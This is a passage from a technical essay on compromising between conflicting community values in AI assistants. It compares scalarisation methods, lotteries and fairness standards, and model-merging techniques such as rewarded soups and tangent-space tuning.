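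*Linear scalarisation*, which combines several objectives into one by a weighted sum, can't select outcomes in the dent. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains that such a line can't be tangent to a non-convex part of the front. As the developer moves the line inwards from above, it always touches A or C before B.

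The dent disappears if the assistant may choose at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when a policy is picked at random from two, each community's expected outcome is the average of its outcomes under both, weighted by their probabilities. An even lottery between A and C therefore gives each community an expected 2, which is more than either gets from B. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show that with random policies the achievable outcomes form a convex shape with flat sides, here a triangle, and that weighted sums can then find every Pareto-optimal policy. Without randomness, weighted sums can miss some. The lottery can also be simple. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for any scoring rule that rises whenever one objective improves and the others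 stay the same, some optimal policy mixes at most as many non-random policies as there are objectives.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets each stakeholder choose from a set of policies instead of picking a midpoint for everyone. It learns one reward model for each of several teachers with conflicting preferences, then trains policies that weight those rewards differently. Because it combines the rewards linearly, the set it aims for leaves out compromises where the Pareto front curves inward. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that such a set is sufficient if users can mix the policies in it. If they want one fixed compromise, they may need a policy outside the set.

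*Chebyshev scalarisation* can find B. It starts from an *ideal point*, the best score each community could get if the other didn't matter, which here is 4 for both. It then selects the option that minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max over communities i of λ_i × (best_i − score_i)

With weights of 0.5 each, A and C both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5 × 4 = 2, while B's is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so B wins. B remains the best single reply as long as the religious community's weight is between about 0.38 and 0.62. This method can select B even though it lies in a dent, because outcomes with the same largest weighted shortfall form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line.

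When lotteries are available, Chebyshev scalarisation also lets a developer set the odds through the weight. With a weighted sum, every lottery between A and C ties at w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of the two replies always wins. Under Chebyshev scalarisation, the chance of A equals the religious community's weight, so a developer who wants A 30% of the time can set that weight to 0.3. Qiu and colleagues prefer the method for this reason.

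Chebyshev scalarisation has been less straightforward in practice. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that the ideal point is not readily available during learning, and uses a moving estimate. It found a smoothed version of the method the most robust on strongly non-convex fronts. In an experiment with 11 sets of weights, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that Chebyshev scalarisation reached several solutions on the front but missed part of it. Both this method and the weighted sum also lost some solutions they had found earlier in training.

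### Fairness in expectation or in each outcome

Whether the lottery between A and C is better than B depends on whether one judges fairness before or after the draw. The lottery is better under *ex-ante* fairness, which compares expected scores before the draw, because the worse-off community expects 2 from the lottery and 1.5 from B. *Ex-post* fairness uses the scores after the draw. One community always ends up with 0 under the lottery, so the average score of the worse-off community is 0, compared with 1.5 under B. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) studies the same contrast for costs, comparing the largest expected cost with the expected largest cost.

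A stricter ex-post standard requires every possible outcome to be fair. A lottery doesn't help meet this standard, because if all its results are fair, the developer could have chosen one of them directly. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves a version of this for rules that allocate goods.

The best argument for the lottery is that both communities prefer it beforehand. A draw may also be fairer in itself, as with the coin toss between Ann and Bob. This argument goes back to Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). But someone who ranks outcomes by their worst-off member knows before the draw that they will prefer B to any result, so it seems odd for them to choose the lottery.

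If an assistant holds a separate lottery in each of 100 conversations, there is about a 1% chance that either community's average score falls below 1.5. The lottery is then fair to the two communities as groups, in outcome as well as in expectation. But a grieving user who asks once still gets a score of either 4 or 0, and a municipality that decides by lottery where to put its turbines draws only once.

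Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each person by a language model and measure that person's utility for a statement by how likely the model is to write it. Their standard depends on whether a random statement is acceptable. When it is, they choose the lottery over statements that maximises the Nash product of expected utilities. This lottery is in the *ex-ante core*, meaning that no group could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its choice.

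In the example, each community's share is one half, and using that half on its favourite reply gives it 0.5 × 4 = 2. Always giving B is therefore in the core when B is worth 3, but not when B is worth 1.5. In the second case, the even lottery between A and C is in the core, because neither community can get more than 2 alone.

When the group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson instead search for the one that is best for the least satisfied person. Their search left that person better off than the baselines did, including the Habermas Machine. They don't claim that either standard is right in general, and the choice between them depends on whether the group will accept a randomly drawn statement.

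### Equal steps and sudden switches

A developer might offer users a slider between the two communities and expect each step to change the assistant by a similar amount. The table shows how often the assistant gives the faith-based reply with B still at 1.5.

| Weight on the religious community | Weighted rewards, β = 1 | Weighted rewards, β = 10 | Mixed policies, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
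| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When β is 10, raising the weight w from 0 to 0.45 has almost no effect, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 reverses the assistant's behaviour. A's average reward exceeds C's by 8w − 4, which is only 0.4 when w is 0.55. But training multiplies this difference by 10 before taking the exponential, so the odds of A against C are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Without the KL term, the behaviour would switch abruptly at w = 0.5.

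Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive a formula for how fast the outcome moves along the Pareto front as the weight changes. For a single prompt, in the notation used here, it is

speed = β × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × variance of (r₁ − r₂)

where the variance is over the replies the current policy gives. The outcome moves fastest when the policy is split between replies that the communities disagree about. In the example with β at 10, the variance is about 16 at a weight of 0.5, 1.1 at 0.45, and less than 0.00001 at 0.25.

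Their remedy is to train policies at several weights, measure the distances between the results, and choose new weights that space the results more evenly. In a standard test that trades the value of treasure against travel time, evenly spaced weights left the longest gap 17 times as long as the shortest, and their method reduced this ratio to 1.45. They also trained a small language model to balance the quality of summaries against factual accuracy. The ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but the 2.9 is weak evidence because it varied so much between batches. The method measures distance in rewards, so even spacing also depends on units, and tripling one community's scores would change which steps count as equal.

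### What to require of a path

Instead of defending one midpoint, a developer can set conditions for the whole path from one value system to the other. Four seem reasonable:

- *Correct endpoints*: at each end, the assistant behaves as it would if the developer had built it for that community alone.
- *Continuity*: a small move along the path changes the probabilities of replies only slightly.
- *No needless loss*: at no point could the developer have given both communities more.
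- *Independence of units*: multiplying one community's scores by a constant doesn't change the path.

Training methods do not always reach the correct endpoints. Hu and colleagues study a path between the starting policy and a policy that matches people's preferences, and require a training method to reach both ends. In one test, the preferences implied probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three replies, but as the pull towards the starting policy weakened, DPO and a related method converged on giving the first reply every time. A developer therefore has to decide whether a community's endpoint is its favourite reply or a mix of replies that reflects its members' choices.

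The table compares the methods for two communities. The rows for single replies and lotteries leave out the KL term and use each community's favourite reply as that community's endpoint.

| Method | Correct endpoints | Continuity | No needless loss | Independence of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reply by weighted sum | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Policy trained on weighted rewards (geometric mean) | Yes | Yes | Only if the KL term counts | No |
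| Arithmetic mixture of trained policies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lottery between the two favourite replies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chebyshev, single replies | Yes | No | Only compared with other single replies | No |
| Chebyshev, lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted Nash product, lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether averaging the rewards or mixing the policies gives the communities a higher expected score depends on how much B is worth. When B was worth 3, averaging the rewards gave both communities more, by 2.58 to 2.27. When B is worth 1.5, mixing the policies gives them more, by 1.96 to 1.88, because it produces the weak middle reply less often. Even then, the policy trained on average rewards is better if the objective includes closeness to the starting policy, because it maximises that objective. If only the communities' scores count, the even lottery between A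 and C beats both.

The units of the scores affect the two kinds of mixture differently. Suppose B is worth 3 again and the secular community triples its scores to 0, 9 and 12. Averaging the rewards then gives B and C about 50% each and cuts A from 21% to about 1%. Mixing the policies still gives A 36% of the time, because the religious community's assistant answers half the time however large the other community's scores are. Normalising the scores first would remove the effect in both cases, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

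The weighted Nash product method maximises (1 − t) log u₁ + t log u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the communities' expected gains over having no agreement. Suppose no agreement is worth 0 to each. With B at 1.5, the path gives A with probability 1 − t and C with probability t. With B at 3, it moves from A to B over the first quarter of the path, stays at B for the middle half, and moves to C over the last quarter. Changing one community's units again doesn't change the result. The method meets all four conditions, but it doesn't give equal steps and the developer still has to choose a disagreement point.

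### Rankings and conflicting constraints

These paths all require numbers. The religious community ranks A above B above C, and the secular community ranks them in reverse. Both rankings stay the same whether B is worth 3 or 1.5, so if the developer has only rankings, the midpoint can't reflect the change that made B a poor compromise.

A common way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs of options they order differently. The two communities disagree about all three pairs, so a ranking halfway between them would have to differ from each on one and a half pairs, which no strict ranking can do. Averaging each option's positions in the two rankings produces a three-way tie, which gives the assistant no guidance.

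When two communities rank four replies in opposite orders, a halfway ranking disagrees with each community on three of the six pairs of replies. Six rankings do this. If the first community ranks the replies A, B, C, D, one of the six is A, D, C, B, which puts that community's favourite first. Another is D, A, B, C, which puts the other community's favourite first. Adding a fourth reply has raised the number of midpoints from none to six, and choosing among them means favouring one side.

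Constraints sometimes have a numerical midpoint. If one community insists on keeping 90 hectares of forest and another on keeping 40, the developer can propose 65. But the first community meant 90 as a minimum, so it regards 65 as a violation.

When one community requires any reply to mention God and another forbids it, there is no number to average. An assistant could vary the share of its replies that mention God from none to all, which would give a continuous path between the two rules with a midpoint at half. But every reply would still break one community's rule, and someone who holds such a rule absolutely has no reason to consider breaking it half the time a compromise.

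## Interpolating between models trained on different values

A developer who wants several compromises between the religious and the secular assistant can train a new model for each one, or keep the two assistants and combine their probabilities, which means running both for every reply. *Model merging* avoids both the extra training and the need to run two models. It averages the two assistants' parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns a prompt into a reply) to produce one new model.

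### One model per value, then an average

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, first used merging to trade off different rewards. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Take one pretrained model and make a copy for each reward.
2. Train each copy on its own reward, with the same method and settings.
3. Average the copies' parameters, giving each copy a weight. For two copies with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the merged model is (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂.
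4. Try several weights on a small set of prompts and keep the one that scores best for the user.

Only the second step involves training, with one run per community, so a slider with 11 positions between two communities takes 2 training runs instead of 11. Five communities with weights in steps of 10% allow 1,001 compromises, and merging still needs only 5 runs.

In their main test, Rame and colleagues trained copies of LLaMA-7B to summarise texts. One reward model favoured complete summaries and the other favoured factually accurate ones. They compared the merged models with models trained directly on weighted sums of the two rewards. They scored each method by the area between its Pareto front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and direct training 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and direct training 1.186. Merging performed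 about as well as direct training and required far less training.

They also averaged four copies of an assistant, each trained with a different reward model. This is weaker evidence about conflicting values, because all four reward models scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in how their developers built them.

### When the line between two models stays good

It isn't obvious that averaging two models' parameters should work, because even models that behave identically can have a useless average. For example, suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. It returns its input unchanged with parameters (1, 1) and also with (−1, −1), but the average of the two is (0, 0), which returns 0 for every input.

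Now suppose both models started at (1, 1) and training moved them only a little, to (1.2, 1) and (1, 0.8). The first multiplies its input by 1.2 and the second by 0.8. Their midpoint, (1.1, 0.9), multiplies it by 0.99, which is very close to 1, the average of 1.2 and 0.8.

Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if performance stays good along the straight line between their parameters. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured this with the *error barrier*, the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two endpoints. They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting parameters, varying only random details such as the order of the images. For all but the smallest network, error on the line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing.

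The result changed when they trained a single network for a while before copying it. Copies of one small network stayed connected after sharing only 3% of their training, while copies of a larger one needed to share 20%. Copies therefore need some shared training as well as the same starting numbers, and pretraining supplies a lot of it. Rame and colleagues note that pretraining keeps the copies from drifting far apart, and that models trained from scratch aren't connected.

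*Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) suggests a theoretical reason why interpolation works better when models stay close to their starting point. Near that point, a model's outputs change roughly in proportion to changes in its parameters, so averaging the parameters roughly averages the outputs.

With a single measure of performance, a barrier of zero means that the merged model's loss never exceeds the average loss of the endpoints, as *Model Merging* (2026) explains. Two communities have two measures, so Rame and colleagues require a version of the condition for every reward R:

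R((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) ≥ (1 − t)R(θ₁) + tR(θ₂)

The right-hand side is also how well a community would be served on average if a weighted coin toss decided which of the two assistants answers. The condition therefore requires the merged model to serve each community at least as well as the coin toss would.

Whether it does depends on the communities' values as well as on the training. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If merging exactly averages the raw scores, the result is the geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities. If we treat each reply to the grieving user as a single token, the earlier comparison between the geometric mean and the coin toss applies. The condition holds when both communities score the mixed reply at 3, but fails when they score it at 1.5, even with a perfect merge, because the communities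 then have no good middle reply.

### Successes and failures

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, merged models that solve competitive programming problems, where a program must be both correct and fast. They trained a separate copy of the same starting model at each of six levels of reward strictness, from requiring a program to pass only the tests with small inputs to requiring it to pass every test. On hard problems, lenient training led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, strict training led to more that gave wrong answers, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. Merging a lenient copy with a strict one reproduced this trade-off at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

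The two rewards don't really oppose each other, since an ideal program that passes every test also passes the small ones. In the case of the grieving user, however, the two communities have no favourite reply in common.

The flat solve rate also hid large changes in which problems the models solved. Zheng and colleagues tested weights between the two original models and some way beyond both. The models solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every weight, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some. If these problems were users, changing the weight would help some and fail others, but the average would barely change.

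Merging failed in an experiment on MO-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Adikari and colleagues trained two control policies from the same starting parameters, one for a simulated teacher who preferred speed and one for a simulated teacher who preferred saving energy. The table gives the average returns of the merged policies over five runs.

| Weight on teacher B's policy | Return for teacher A (speed) | Return for teacher B (energy) |
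|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

At the midpoint, each teacher's return is about a third of what it is at 0.2 or 0.8. This looks like an error barrier. A conflict of values can't explain it, because the two returns rise and fall together, whereas in a trade-off one would rise as the other fell.

LEMUR, which trains policies directly on weighted rewards, found better compromises than merging did. Its best compromise scored 4,886 on a measure that gives the worse-off teacher twice the weight of the other. On the same measure, the returns in the table give about 600 for the midpoint and 1,840 for the best merge. The comparison somewhat favours LEMUR, since its figure comes from the best of several policies, but the difference is large.

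Adikari and colleagues suggest that the two policies had left the region where averaging works. They don't say whether the shared starting parameters came from earlier training. If those parameters were random, the failure is expected from Frankle and colleagues' results and is weak evidence about language models that share a long pretraining.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether a developer who has trained models at a few compromises between values can merge them to get the compromises in between. Using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, they trained language models with the weight on helpfulness at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. To reach a weight such as 0.3, they either merged the two neighbouring models or used the nearest one. They compared each option's scores with those of a model trained directly at that weight.

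| Method | Gap in helpfulness score | Gap in harmlessness score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging the two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Nearest of six trained models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 1.69 |
| Nearest of three trained models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.40 |

Merging came closest overall, but at a weight of 0.9 it missed the directly trained model's helpfulness score by a wide margin. This is surprising because the two merged models were trained at nearby weights, 0.8 and 1. Each trained model consists of the original plus a small *adapter*, which stores the change as a product of two matrices. The method averages the matrices separately, which may partly explain the miss, because this doesn't give the average of the products. Average value weights and average interpretations didn't give the average verdict for the same reason.

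Chance could also explain the miss, because Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once and the directly trained model at 0.9 may have been unusual. Their gaps measure how far a merged model is from the directly trained one, so a merged model that did better would also count as a miss.

### Making models easier to merge

One way to bring the copies closer together is to change what they learn from. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, argue that models interfere with each other when merged largely because their training data contain comparisons on which the values disagree. They score each comparison for consistency and discard those with low scores. For two values, the score is

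consistency = (g₁ + g₂) / (√2 × √(g₁² + g₂²))

where g₁ and g₂ are how much higher the preferred response scores than the rejected one under each value's reward model, after normalisation by standard deviation. The score is 1 if both values favour the preferred response equally, 0 if they cancel out, and −1 if both favour the rejected response equally. A threshold of about 0.7 keeps only comparisons on which both values agree with the recorded choice.

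The table gives their results for LLaMA2-7B on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness, with a threshold of 0.7. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness copy, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness copy, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Merge of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness copy, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness copy, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
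| Merge of the filtered copies | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The final merge is clearly better than the plain merge. Much of the improvement comes from filtering, since the filtered helpfulness copy already beats the plain merge on both scores without any merging. The plain merge did not hit a barrier. It scored 1.62 on helpfulness and −0.01 on harmlessness, while the straight line between the two unfiltered copies' scores would give a harmlessness of about −1.87 at the same helpfulness.

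There is much less to trade off between the filtered copies, which are only 0.85 points apart on helpfulness and 0.59 on harmlessness, compared with 3.99 and 3.67 for the unfiltered copies. Xu and colleagues likewise report that stricter filtering makes the front better but shorter.

For two communities this would be a serious loss. Suppose again that the religious community scores the faith-based, mixed and secular replies at 4, 3 and 0, and the secular community scores them at 0, 3 and 4. The religious community's preferences then have a consistency of −0.45 for faith-based over mixed, 0.45 for mixed over secular, and 0 for faith-based over secular. A threshold of 0.7 discards all three. The community's copy would learn only the preferences that the other community also accepts, which is close to the unanimity order, and the slider would interpolate between two nearly identical assistants.

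Xu and colleagues also merged models for three values: helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Their method's average score was 2.39, compared with 1.42 for the next-best multi-value method and 0.19 for plain merging. But the average combines scores from three reward models with no common unit, and it is dominated by the honesty scores, which range from −14.4 to 4.4 across the methods. The next-best method scored higher on harmlessness, at 0.46 compared with 0.11.

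Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, adjust the rewards instead of the data. Their system generates dangerous but realistic traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars. They train two copies of the model on rewards that mix these objectives, one mostly danger and the other mostly realism, and then merge the copies. They report more realistic scenarios than competing methods produce, with competitive levels of danger. The drawback is again at the endpoints, since an assistant trained 80% on the religious community's reward and 20% on the secular one's isn't the assistant the religious community would have built for itself.

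A different repair leaves the data and rewards alone and changes the model. Since merging works when outputs change in proportion to parameters, Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, makes this proportionality exact during training. The method replaces the model with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

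output = f(θ₀) + J × (change in parameters)

Here f(θ₀) is the original model's output, and the matrix J gives the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. Training on one objective produces one change in parameters, and the developer can add several such changes together in any proportion. The combined model's output is then exactly the same combination of the separate models' outputs, so a jump like the one from (1, 1) to (0, 0) cannot happen.

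Erdogan tested the method on a model with 1 billion parameters, using 6,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and verbosity. On 100 prompts, the combined models were generally more helpful than ordinary merges at the same or lower verbosity. They also remained stable when the weight on the verbosity change rose to 5, where some ordinary merges became much less helpful. Training took about 3.5 hours per objective instead of 2.5. Ordinary merging reached lower verbosity in places, though with very low helpfulness, so the approximation may rule out some behaviour at the extremes. The guarantee also covers only the approximate model, so proportionality becomes approximate again if the developer loads the combined change into the original network. Because the method makes the averaging of raw scores exact, it does not help communities that have no good middle reply.

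The last approach avoids merging by training a single *weight-conditioned* model, which takes the desired weights as part of its input. Erdogan describes one such method, *Directional Preference Alignment*, which first learns a reward model with a separate score for each objective, then trains one policy on many weightings. A user who asks for 30% religious and 70% secular values gets a reply from the same parameters as every other user. *SteerLM* works similarly but takes target levels of attributes such as humour or toxicity instead of weights. Neither method interpolates between two models, so neither can encounter a barrier between them. But the policy has to learn how to respond to each weighting, and a developer should test the ones that training covered thinly. Directional Preference Alignment also optimises a weighted sum, so it shares the weakness of weighted sums on non-convex fronts.

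| Method | Training for N value systems | Adding one more | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | One run per compromise | New runs for every compromise that includes it | Any weighting the developer pays for |
| Plain merging | N runs | One run | Mixtures of the N copies, if no barrier separates them |
| Merging after filtering | N runs on less data, plus N reward models | Filter again and retrain every copy | A better but shorter range |
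| Tangent-space tuning | N runs, each about 40% longer in Erdogan's test | One run | Combinations that stay stable, within what the approximation allows |
| Weight-conditioned model | One longer run, plus a reward for each value system | Retrain the model | Weightings similar to those in training |

The method that needs the fewest resources therefore depends on whether the list of communities is fixed. If new communities are likely to join, plain merging and tangent-space tuning have an advantage because the existing copies don't have to change. If the list is settled and the developer has a reward model for each community, a weight-conditioned model avoids relying on connectivity between copies.

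### Evidence from communities

These experiments trade off completeness against accuracy, speed against energy, correctness against efficiency, and helpfulness against harmlessness or verbosity. These are attributes of a response or an action, and the same person can want both attributes in a pair. A merged model that is fairly helpful and fairly harmless may suit that person. That doesn't mean a religious and a secular community would both accept an assistant that is fairly religious.

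The judges in the language experiments were also mostly reward models. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge, and its judgments sometimes differed from the reward models' scores. For example, one competing method got good reward scores, but GPT-4 seldom preferred its replies. Tsoi and Dönmez found that long, repetitive replies distorted the scores in one of their datasets. When they prevented the repetition, the scores for both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15, and much of the apparent conflict between the objectives disappeared.

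A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that merges models trained on the preferences of different countries or groups and asks members of those groups to judge the result. The materials for one exist, such as the human preferences in *CARE* (2025) about answers on Chinese, Arabic and Japanese culture. A version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on them performed almost the same as the original on general benchmarks, so the tuning seems to have done little damage to its other abilities. But training a model on knowledge about a culture is different from training it on that culture's values, and models tuned on knowledge about three cultures might merge easily because what they learned did not conflict.

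Countries may also be the wrong units. Zhang and colleagues surveyed preferences in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found wide disagreement within each country but similar distributions across the five. They suggest this may be because their prompts were everyday and non-political. On such prompts, five national models would probably end up close together, so merging them would seem to work. But pooling each country's choices to train its model would already have hidden the disagreement within that country.

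A developer can check how often two objectives conflict before training anything. Tsoi and Dönmez count the pairs of responses in which each objective favours a different response. In human-annotated data, helpfulness and correctness conflicted in 2.7% of pairs, and a single model could improve both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4%, and the models had to trade one for the other. The count didn't predict the results for data annotated by GPT-4. Still, a developer could use the same count for two communities to see whether a slider between their values would make much difference.

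If there is, the condition from Rame and colleagues suggests a comparison. The developer would train one copy of the same pretrained model on each community's choices, merge the copies, and show members of both communities replies without saying which system wrote them. Some replies would come from the merged model, some from one of the two copies picked by coin toss, and some from a model trained on everyone's choices together. If either community rates the merged model's replies below the coin-toss replies, the merge has failed that community, regardless of the reward models' scores.
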